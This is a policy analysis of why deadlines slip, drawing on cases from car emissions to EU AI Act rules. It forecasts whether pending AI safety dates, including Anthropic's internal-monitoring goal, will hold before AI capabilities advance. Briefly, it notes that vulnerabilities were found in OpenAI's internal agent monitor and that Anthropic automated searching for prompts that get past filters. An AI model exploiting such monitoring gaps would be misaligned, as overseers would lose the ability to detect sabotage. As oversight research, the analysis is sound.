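| UK electric-car quotas, from 2024 | Law | Yes | Yes | Borrowing from later years | Chargers | Yes | Government | Percentages kept, terms weakened | 1.0 |
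| Train braking, 2015 | Law | No | No fixed amounts | No | Spectrum, permits, suppliers | Partly | Congress | Delay | 1.7 |
| Train braking, 2018 to 2020 | Law | Yes | Yes | Conditional two years | Same | Partly | Congress | Outer limit held | 1.0 (1.6 against 2018) |
| CFCs and halons | Treaty | Trade limits | Yes | Essential uses | None | Partly | Members' vote | Held, early | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Methyl bromide | Treaty | Trade limits | Yes | Yearly exemptions | None | For some crops | Members' vote | Delay | 1.5 |
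| Ship fuel, 2020 | Treaty | Yes | No | One review | Refiners | Yes | IMO members | Held | 1.0 |
| Company climate targets, 2020 | Voluntary | No | Rarely | Not needed | Varies | Varies | Each company | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% unreported | None |
| EU high-risk AI rules | Law | Doubtful | No | No | Standards | Partly | EU legislators | Delay | 1.3 and 1.6 so far |
| EU general-purpose AI duties | Law | Not in first year | No | No | Code of practice | Yes | EU legislators | Held | 1.0 |
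| Colorado AI law, 2026 | Law | Yes | No | No | None | Yes | Legislature | Delay, then abandonment | 1.5 for its replacement |
| California AI Transparency Act | Law | Yes | No | No | Industry standards | Partly | Legislature | Delay | 1.5 |
| California SB 53 | Law | Yes | No | No | None | Yes | Legislature | Held | 1.0 |
| Seoul safety frameworks, 2025 | Voluntary | No | No | Not needed | None | Yes | Each company | 10 of the first 16 published | At least 2.1 for the rest |
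| OpenAI alignment goal, 2027 | Voluntary | No | Informal | Not needed | None | No | OpenAI | Abandonment | None |
| Anthropic safety goals, 2026 | Voluntary | No | No | Not needed | Few | Mostly | Anthropic | 5 of 7 held | 0.7 to 4.2 |

Fourteen of the binding deadlines have arrived or been moved, and five of them held. Here, the railways' 2020 limit counts as a separate deadline, and the easing of the UK quotas counts as a slip.

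| Feature | Held where present | Held where absent, partial or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Usable penalty | 4 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Interim milestones | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Escape clause or scheduled review | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Outside dependency | 3 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
| Substitute fully available | 3 of 6 | 2 of 8 |

None of these gaps means much by itself, because reclassifying a single case would shift most of them. The close comparisons between pairs of cases and some much larger samples are more informative.

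### Penalties

The exhaust limits and the first railway deadline fit the claim that a penalty keeps a deadline from slipping only if someone is willing to impose it. Full enforcement would have stopped car production in one case and much rail traffic in the other, and Congress moved both dates. The railways are the cleanest comparison because the same companies faced the same regulator twice. The 2020 deadline held, and it was much easier to enforce than the 2015 one because few companies were still behind. But the companies had also had five more years to do the work.

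Six of the ten dates with a usable penalty slipped anyway, usually because the body in charge changed the rule before firms had to pay. Expecting a fine also gives firms a reason to lobby, as European carmakers did when they cited €15 billion in expected fines. A usable penalty seems to help when compliance is expensive, but it only discourages firms from missing the date and doesn't stop legislators from moving it.

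US federal agencies offer a larger test because Congress often sets deadlines for them to issue regulations. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) used agencies' own entries in the government's list of planned rules from 1995 to 2014. Agencies met 47.4% of 2,684 deadlines set by Congress, but nearly 80% of just under 600 set by courts. According to *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), an agency that misses a deadline set by Congress mainly risks a lawsuit, and the judge will often just set a new date. An agency that defies a court order risks being held in contempt, although judges very rarely fine or jail officials.

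The gap probably exaggerates what courts achieve, because courts often set dates late in the process and the agency may help choose them. In 1993 a union and the campaign group Public Citizen asked the US workplace safety agency to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic industrial chemical. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. Public Citizen sued again in 2002, with another union, and won. The agency then agreed on a timetable and met both dates, the second in February 2006. Atherley presents this as a success for court deadlines, and in a sense it was, but by then more than twelve years had passed since the first request.

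Congress has sometimes written penalties for missed deadlines that take effect without a court ruling. A 1984 waste law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 32 months to decide whether certain hazardous wastes could still go into the ground, and banned the practice if the agency did not decide. Lawyers call this a hammer provision. In most of the cases in the table, the old technology stayed in use when a date slipped, so delay benefited those who wanted to keep using it. A hammer provision reverses that incentive. Wu doubts that Congress could use such provisions often, because it would have to work out in advance what should happen if each rule were late.

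### How late American agencies are

Wu also describes a 2008 study by the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell. About 8% of the rulemakings they examined had a statutory deadline. Agencies finished an average of 386 days after these deadlines, or 508 days for significant rules. A rule due in two years that arrived 386 days late would have a delay ratio of 1.5. Yet the deadlines sped rules up by about 100 days on average, though by less at many agencies. A deadline can therefore speed up work even when it is missed, as the early arrival of catalytic converters also suggests.

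Estimates of the EPA's own record differ enormously.

| Study | Deadlines examined | Met on time |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 338 under three parts of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments | 11% |
| CEI | More than 1,000 under the Clean Air Act | 16% |
| Atherley | 312 under all the EPA's laws | 64.5% |

GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) is the most careful of the three for the law it covers, because GAO went through a list of every required action with EPA officials. It found that 37 actions were completed on time, 256 were completed late and 45 were still unmet. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, puts the average delay at 4.3 years. Atherley's rate is probably too high. He had to leave out about 1,600 deadlines across all agencies, many for lack of clear information, and he counted temporary rules as finished ones.

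Some of the EPA's overdue work has stayed overdue for years. In 2005, GAO listed 19 late reviews of the health risks that remained after industries had met their first pollution standards. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) still called for a plan to complete overdue reviews of this kind.

The number of regulated parties, which was not among the features chosen at the start, also seems to matter. The EPA met 8 of its 26 deadlines (31%) for the acid rain programme, which was aimed at power plants, but only 13 of 229 (6%) for hazardous air pollutants, which came from 174 categories of source. Under the Montreal Protocol, deadlines held better for CFCs, which had few producers, than for methyl bromide, which thousands of farms used. But California's quota covered only seven carmakers and still slipped.

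Workload probably also affects whether deadlines hold. According to Atherley, agencies met over 70% of their deadlines in 2000 but under 35% in 2011, when banking and health care laws required many complicated rules. Congress had asked for more than 400 banking rules within a year. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) likewise treats delay as a problem of managing limited staff and political obstacles, which a larger penalty would not necessarily solve.

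### Available substitutes

The best predictor of how late a binding deadline will be is whether a substitute exists. The two rules with no substitute have ratios from 2.3 to 5.2. Where a substitute was partly available, the late cases have ratios from 1.3 to 1.7. Where a substitute was fully available, the EU's 2025 car limit has a ratio of at most 1.3, and Colorado's smaller replacement law has a ratio of 1.5. CFCs and methyl bromide are the best pair to compare, since the same treaty covered both.

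Construction projects show a similar gradient. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a late and costly dam, compares projects' actual and planned durations. It measures duration from the decision to build to the start of operations, so its figures convert directly into delay ratios.

| Project type | Projects in sample | Share finished late | Average delay ratio |
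|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 93% | 1.65 |
| Rail | 308 | 80% | 1.48 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 80% | 1.42 |
| Wind power | 53 | 64% | 1.22 |
| Roads | 963 | 71% | 1.20 |
| Power lines | 50 | 12% | 1.08 |
| Solar power | 39 | 22% | 1.00 |

Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that fast, modular projects perform best. A solar farm, for example, is one small unit installed thousands of times, whereas builders design much of a dam or a nuclear plant for its site. Most of the late deadlines in the main table have higher ratios than the average railway, but the comparison is unfair because the construction averages include projects that finished on time. Builders also set their schedules after much of the design work, while Congress chose the exhaust date before anyone had a design.

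The availability of a substitute is a poorer guide to whether legislators will keep a rule intact. Electric cars were on sale when the EU adopted its 2035 target, and Colorado's firms could follow an existing risk-management framework. Yet the EU is close to weakening its target, and Colorado repealed its law. In both cases, opponents objected mainly to the cost and to the obligation itself.

### Outside dependencies

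In these cases, unready technology was a more common stated cause of delay than outside dependencies. It was the usual explanation for the delays to the exhaust limits, California's quota and the methyl bromide phaseout. Outside dependencies were the EU's official reason for postponing its high-risk AI rules, and Volvo mentioned chargers when it dropped its electric-only promise. Rishi Sunak cited costs to families, Colorado's critics cited the expense of compliance, and Anthropic said that other security work mattered more. EPA officials told GAO that consultation, competing priorities and lawsuits had slowed them.

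The railways are a borderline case. Permits and spectrum came last in their survey, but 21 of 29 railways named the regulator's testing and approvals, which only the regulator could supply. Even if these are counted with permits and spectrum, integrating and testing the components still came first, since 22 railways named it.

The reasons people give for a delay may also differ from its actual cause. Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that bad weather, difficult ground and changes of scope are so common that a sound schedule would allow for them, so the root cause is the estimate. The planners of a tunnel at Niagara in Ontario added 36 weeks to the tunnelling contract to be 90% certain of meeting the schedule, but the project finished 42 months late. The same reasoning applies to the late AI standards, because firms depended on others for them and that dependence was predictable.

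The EU AI Act provides the most useful comparison, because its duties on general-purpose models and its high-risk rules both relied on documents that came late. The code of practice for general-purpose models appeared three weeks before the duties began, and the EU kept the date. The standards for the high-risk rules were not going to be ready when those rules were due to apply. A late supplier therefore seems to threaten a deadline mainly when it won't deliver in time for the deadline itself. Deadlines also seem more likely to hold when suppliers have their own reason to hurry. Refiners could sell cleaner ship fuel, and the EPA required larger petrol stations to stock unleaded petrol, but nobody could fine the standards bodies for being late.

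### Milestones and escape clauses

Milestones by themselves have a mixed record. California's quota, the EU's car limits and the methyl bromide phase-out all had them, while the ship fuel deadline held without any. Companies that missed their climate targets or stopped reporting on them were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years, but falling behind had no consequences.

Only the second railway deadline really tests the claim that milestones help when extra time depends on meeting them, and the result supports the claim. Almost every railway qualified for the extension and finished by the 2020 limit, although the slowest ones had already forecast that date before the milestones existed. The 1970 Clean Air Act had a looser version of this condition, since carmakers could get a one-year suspension only after a good-faith effort, and they did invest heavily. The claim is plausible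 and nothing here contradicts it, but one success with an obvious alternative explanation is weak evidence for it.

Knowing whether a rule has an escape clause barely helps predict whether its deadline will hold, because legislators can pass a new law to delay it, as they did with the 2015 railway deadline and the high-risk AI rules. The terms of the clause seem to matter more. The ship fuel rule allowed a single review and its deadline held, while the methyl bromide phase-out allowed yearly exemptions and slipped. But the terms may not explain all of that difference, because ships also had a compliant fuel they could buy, while some farmers had no workable alternative.

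### Who can move the date

Deadlines slipped most easily when an ordinary vote could postpone them shortly before they fell due. Legislators postponed the railway deadline and the deadline for the EU's high-risk AI rules this way, whereas the IMO's amendment procedure was too slow to allow a late change to the ship-fuel limit. This supports the time-inconsistency argument, but SB 53's deadline held even though California's legislators could have changed it.

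The Olympic Games are an extreme example of a date that organisers can hardly move. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) puts their average schedule overrun at zero, though the pandemic has since delayed the Tokyo Games by a year. But in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024) found that all 23 Games with usable data went over budget, by 159% on average after inflation, and they suggest the fixed date as one possible reason. Montreal had the worst overrun, at 720%, and its Games still opened without the promised retractable roof. A fixed date does not make a large overrun inevitable, as Beijing in 2008 and Pyeongchang in 2018 each exceeded their budgets by only 2%.

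Meeting a deadline can also lower quality. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews research which found that the US drugs regulator worked faster under deadlines but was more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected. Dan Gardner, who wrote a book on large projects with Flyvbjerg, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that about 8.5% of projects finish on time and on budget, but only 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. Judging projects only by whether they met their deadlines can therefore make them look much more successful than they were.

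### Voluntary targets

Voluntary targets tend to disappear. Most of the companies whose 2020 climate targets slipped never reported a result, several Seoul signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline, and OpenAI disbanded its alignment team without setting a new date for its four-year goal. Binding rules seldom disappear, because changing them takes a vote. US agencies that miss the legal deadline for an environmental review must report it to Congress, and the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *2025 Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025) compiles these reports from across the government.

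The claim is less convincing about weakening. Legislators have repeatedly weakened binding rules, including California's electric-car quota and the EU's duty to train staff in AI. Some companies also postpone openly. HSBC and PepsiCo announced later dates for their climate goals, and Anthropic announced the delay to its secure research environment before the deadline. Anthropic had promised to log every change to its goals, which probably made it harder to drop one quietly.

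The difficulty of the target seems to matter at least as much as its legal status. Companies reported meeting 61% of their 2020 climate targets, while US agencies met 47% of their statutory deadlines, but the climate targets required cuts of only about 3% a year. Energy companies did far worse with a newer technology. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2024) tracked 137 projects that were due to start making hydrogen with renewable electricity in 2022. More than 95% of the capacity first announced for that year was missing, even counting late arrivals from earlier years. The pattern was similar for 207 projects announced for 2023. Some of these announcements were closer to forecasts than to promises, since developers often name a start date before they have committed the money.

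### Weaknesses in the comparison

Twenty cases are too few to separate six features, which can be present or absent in 64 combinations. The cases cover only a handful of these. They are also well known, so the table's low share of dates that held is not an estimate for deadlines in general. The agency and construction samples are better for that, though they concern regulators and builders rather than firms subject to a rule.

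Several features also influence one another. If no substitute exists, a government cannot enforce a heavy penalty without shutting an industry down, so the exhaust limits are evidence that both substitutes and penalties matter, but not of which mattered more. CFCs had few producers, good substitutes and an enforceable rule all at once.

Hindsight can bias any judgement about what was usable or available. It is easy to call a penalty unusable once a government has declined to use it. A stricter study would ask people who did not know the outcomes to classify each deadline from documents written before it fell due.

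Politicians sometimes choose an early date because they expect it to slip. The hydrocarbon limit for car exhausts has a ratio of 2.3 against the date in the Clean Air Act, but would have had a ratio of 1.0 against the later date that the Nixon administration proposed. A high ratio can therefore reflect an ambitious date as well as slow work.

Unfinished cases bias the averages downwards. The EPA's 45 unmet deadlines had no final delay when GAO counted them, just as the slowest Waterloo students had no completion time to include. The EU's 2035 car limit and the UK's 2030 ban have no ratio yet, and the ratios for the high-risk AI rules will rise if the EU postpones them again.

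## What the record implies for AI safety dates now pending

Nine AI safety dates fall due between December 2026 and August 2028: the start dates of laws in New York and Illinois, two EU dates for high-risk AI, and five goals that Anthropic has set itself. We can use the record of earlier deadlines to estimate roughly how likely each date is to slip, and by how long. The estimates here illustrate the method and reflect the situation on 7 December 2026. Each rests on a handful of cases, and someone else could reasonably choose different cases.

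### The method

The method adapts Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasting:

1. Choose past deadlines that resemble the new one in features that seem to matter, such as whether the duty needs an outside standard.
2. Count the deadlines (n) and the ones that slipped (k), and estimate the chance of slippage as (k+1)/(n+2).
3. Multiply the planned time by the delay ratios of similar cases, to get a range of dates on which the promise might be kept if it slips.
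4. Adjust for the particular case, and write down the reason for each adjustment.

The formula in step 2 is Laplace's rule of succession. It works like adding one imaginary deadline that slipped and one that held. If the class contains only one deadline and it held, the raw rate gives the next one a zero chance of slipping, while the rule gives it a 1/3 chance. The correction shrinks as cases accumulate. With 20 slips in 100 cases, the rule gives 21/102, or 20.6%, compared with a raw rate of 20%. The rule assumes that every slippage rate was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases.

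Many dates are also reviewed more than once. The chance that a date survives n reviews is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance that it slips at that review if it has survived the earlier ones. With a 10% risk at each of five reviews, the date has a 59% chance of surviving all five. California promised to review its electric-car quota every two years, which meant about six reviews before 2003. With a 20% risk at each, the 2003 requirement would have had a 26% chance of surviving intact.

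### New York and Illinois: 1 January 2027

The New York and Illinois laws both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The most similar laws are those that make firms disclose something about AI and do not depend on a new outside standard. Three have reached their start dates: California's SB 53, Connecticut's rule on layoff notices, and the EU's duty to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes. None slipped, so the rule of succession gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance that the next such law will slip. In a broader class of five US state AI laws, two slipped (Colorado's law and California's AI Transparency Act), which gives 3/7, or 43%. The narrower class is the better starting point because New York and Illinois require much the same documents as SB 53.

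These rates cover the whole period from signature to start date, and most of that period is over. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That gave firms 179 days, of which 25 remain. New York gave them about a year. Neither state's regular legislative session begins until January.

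Congress could still override both laws. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would do so (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, but would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If Congress passed it, the state duties would lapse and a federal duty would partly replace them.

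A federal standard is unlikely to replace the patchwork of state AI laws by 1 January. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from that month, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork will survive the midterm elections, although the elections could lead to a federal standard later. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that six months after the president warned states not to regulate AI, some were regulating it more.

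A court could act faster than Congress. Enforcement of Colorado's law stopped after xAI sued, and a developer could also sue in New York or Illinois. Allowing for all of this, a reasonable estimate of the chance that each state's date fails to hold is about 5%, within a range of 2% to 10%. A federal law would probably stop both, so the chance that both dates hold is higher than the product of their separate chances.

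California's own officials also have deadlines that day. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists three: the emergency services office must begin publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents, the attorney general must begin reporting on whistleblowers' disclosures, and a consortium must deliver plans for a public computing cluster. These are a different class of task from the companies' frameworks. US federal agencies miss about half of the deadlines Congress sets them, and at that rate one or two of the three would be late. The results may be somewhat better, though, because short reports are easier to produce than regulations.

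### The EU's high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028

The EU has already postponed these dates once, so the closest comparison is with other binding deadlines that an authority had already relaxed. The American hydrocarbon limit slipped again after its first suspension, California weakened its quota again after 1996, and Colorado replaced its law before the second start date. The railways met their outer limit of 2020. With three slips in four cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimated 4/6, or 67%, chance of another slip.

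With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how one counts them. If the railways' deadline was the end of 2018, which most of them missed, all four deadlines slipped and the rule gives 83%. California's AI Transparency Act had not been postponed again shortly before its second start date. Adding it to the original count as a date that held gives 57%.

Estimating the risk at each review point gives a different figure for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software. The standards bodies aim to have the key standards ready around the end of 2026, and if they fail, firms can again argue that the standards are not ready. The risk of a new postponement or a weakening at that point might be 10%. The riskiest time is probably spring 2027. The last postponement took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, and at that pace the Commission would have to propose another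 by late March 2027. A 25% risk seems fair for that period. Lawmakers could also use an urgent procedure in the autumn, as they did for the 2025 car limit, and the risk of that might be another 10%. The probability that the date holds is then 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 61%, so the risk of slippage is 39%.

These three risks are judgements, and doubling them would raise the total to 68%. A range of 35% to 65% covers most plausible estimates. The lower end assumes that the standards arrive and that lawmakers do not want to concede twice. The upper end gives more weight to the record of second deadlines and to the lack of interim milestones for firms.

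The deadlines also depend on notified bodies, the outside organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale. *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, a guide from an independent information site, lists a lack of them among the reasons for the first delay. A notified body may assess only the types of system that its designation covers, so a country could have several and still lack one for a particular product. A shortage matters most for the rules on AI in products, which also face eight more months of lobbying. Another 15% risk in that time would raise the chance that these rules slip to 48%, and 45% to 70% is a reasonable range.

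### Anthropic's five open goals

Two of Anthropic's seven closed goals slipped. Under Laplace's rule of succession, (slips + 1)/(goals + 2), the estimated chance that another goal slips is 3/9, or 33%. None of the three goals that required only a choice, a report or a set of proposals slipped, which gives 20%, or 40% if the policy proposals were a few days late. Two of the four that required building or testing something slipped, which gives 50%. Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to meet its targets on time or early.

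Anthropic controls nearly everything it needs for the two policy papers. The paper on outside evaluators, due on 15 December 2026, can draw on the company's experience of giving them access. The paper on the pace of AI development is due on 15 January 2027. If Anthropic has no proposal by then, it may publish an explanation of why, so it can miss this commitment only by publishing late.

Automated investigation of misuse, due on 1 January 2027, is harder, but Anthropic has limited the first version to possible cyberattacks on some of its products. The company also decides what counts as "minimal" human involvement.

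The internal-monitoring goal, due the same day, has the widest scope. It calls for central records of all critical AI development and for AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or bad behaviour by staff or models, so a system that covered only most of the company would be a weaker version of the goal. Anthropic has made some progress. It now signs all the text its models produce internally, which has already revealed one harmless fault. But a monitoring system can have serious gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the one OpenAI used for its internal agents until July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

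Anthropic's security goal for 1 July 2027 became harder to meet in October, when the company added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. Securing data centres may be delayed for the same reasons as other construction work. But Anthropic needs to complete only a "strong majority" of a list that outsiders cannot see in full.

The table uses delay ratios of 1.2 to 1.6, the range for AI laws that have slipped so far. The last column applies only if the date slips.

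| Date | Slips in the closest class | Rule gives | After adjustment | If it slips, arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York law, 1 January 2027 | 0 of 3 | 20% | 2–10% | March to August 2027 |
| Illinois law, 1 January 2027 | 0 of 3 | 20% | 2–10% | February to April 2027 |
| EU stand-alone systems, 2 December 2027 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 35–65% | March to October 2028 |
| EU systems in products, 2 August 2028 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 45–70% | January to November 2029 |
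| Anthropic, evaluators paper, 15 December 2026 | 0 of 3 | 20% | 10–25% | December 2026 to January 2027 |
| Anthropic, pace paper, 15 January 2027 | 0 of 3 | 20% | 5–20% | February to March 2027 |
| Anthropic, misuse investigations, 1 January 2027 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 30–50% | March to July 2027 |
| Anthropic, internal monitoring, 1 January 2027 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 40–65% | March to July 2027 |
| Anthropic, security improvements, 1 July 2027 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 35–60% | October 2027 to April 2028 |

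Ratios work badly for short plans, as Anthropic's ratio of 4.2 showed. If legislators postponed the Illinois law, they would more likely choose a round date such as 1 July than add five weeks.

At the unadjusted rates, Anthropic's chance of meeting all five goals is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 8%, if the goals are independent. The true figure is probably higher because the same staff and priorities affect several of them, but one or two misses would be ordinary.

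### How fast capabilities are moving

Delaying a safety measure matters more if the danger grows in the meantime. Trains did not become more likely to crash each year while American railways were late in adopting automatic brakes. But AI systems are becoming more capable each year, and the pace seems to have increased at Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of that pace. Bot Mutiny gives its main figures. Over eleven weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if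 the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for that lower figure are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress and that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

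METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

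Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment for the work but used free access to Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

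Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. In her simple model, a developer's progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

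Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Kwa (2026) inferred from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

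These estimates also bear on Anthropic's capability trigger, which applies if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra thought in early November that the company had reached the trigger. Anthropic agreed in its amended securities filing on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. A safeguard tied to a capability can therefore be late because the company is slow to recognise the capability, even if it then follows its policy.

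### The margin between the two timelines

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set its internal-monitoring goal for 1 January 2027, 316 days later. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone systems have a delay ratio of 1.62 counted from signature, or 1.67 from the day the Act came into force. If Anthropic's goal slipped by the same 1.67 ratio, it would be met about 1 August 2027. The company thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before that projected date.

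OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), projects two milestones before then by extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of the year.

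The table shows how many months before each capability date the safety goal would arrive. A minus sign means that the capability comes first.

| Capability date | Monitoring on time | Monitoring at 1.67 | Security on time | Security at 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 (taken as end of March) | 3 | −4 | −3 | −14 |
| Mid-2027 | 6 | −1 | 0 | −11 |
| End of 2027 | 12 | 5 | 6 | −5 |
| March 2028 | 15 | 8 | 9 | −2 |

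The dates describe slightly different capabilities, and early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible rather than a central forecast. The company would also still have some protection if it met its goal late. Anthropic wrote in February that its existing monitoring was enough to show a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage by the models of the time.

Even so, Anthropic would have no margin before the two earlier dates if it met the security goal on schedule, and none before any of the four if the goal took as long as the AI Act. Faster progress also makes each month of delay matter more. If capabilities keep improving at twice the old pace, they will advance as much during a seven-month delay to a safety measure as they used to in fourteen months.

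### Does the older record apply to AI?

Carmakers had to build factories, and railways had to put up antennas, but most AI safety measures are software or documents. This is a good reason to expect shorter delays for some company goals, such as the misuse investigations. It is a weaker reason to expect them for the laws. The European standards needed no construction, but the first still took 1.7 times as long as planned because experts had to agree. Software was also one of the railways' main problems.

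Another objection, that AI will speed up safety work too, applies best to tasks that are easy to score, because AI improves fastest at those. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's automated search for ways around its safeguards, which finished 87 days early, and finding a prompt that gets past a filter is easy to score. Anthropic's alignment goal was harder to specify, and the company retired it with parts incomplete.

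Safety work would also have to speed up at least as much as capability work for safety measures to still arrive first. If AI halved the time remaining for both, a measure due six months before a dangerous capability would arrive only three months before it, and waiting for a legislature or an auditor could use up those three months. Anthropic says it worked on the pace paper because automated research could move faster than governance or safety measures. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the extra effort goes into safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped that part of the study midway.

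Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and deadlines that cover only a few firms have sometimes slipped less. The estimates for New York and Illinois already reflect this, since SB 53 covers the same small group. The pattern doesn't apply to the EU's high-risk rules, which cover far more firms.

The strongest reason to doubt the margins in the table is that capability forecasts can also slip. AI researchers are presumably as prone to the planning fallacy as psychology students, and announcing an early date can attract money and staff. OpenAI has met one dated capability goal, its research intern, on time. With no slips in one case, the rule gives its next goal, the automated researcher, a 1/3 chance of slipping. If the automated researcher took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as planned, counted from October 2025, it would arrive between September 2028 and September 2029. Both of Anthropic's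 goals would then come first, even if they took 1.67 times as long as planned.

Recent forecasts of AI progress, however, have mostly been too slow. Early in 2026 the best measured model could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, and the past trend implied that this task length would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month after making forecasts for the year, a METR researcher concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering were much too conservative. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These few errors do not show that the next forecasts will also be too slow, but they make it unwise to plan safety work on the assumption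 that capabilities will arrive late.
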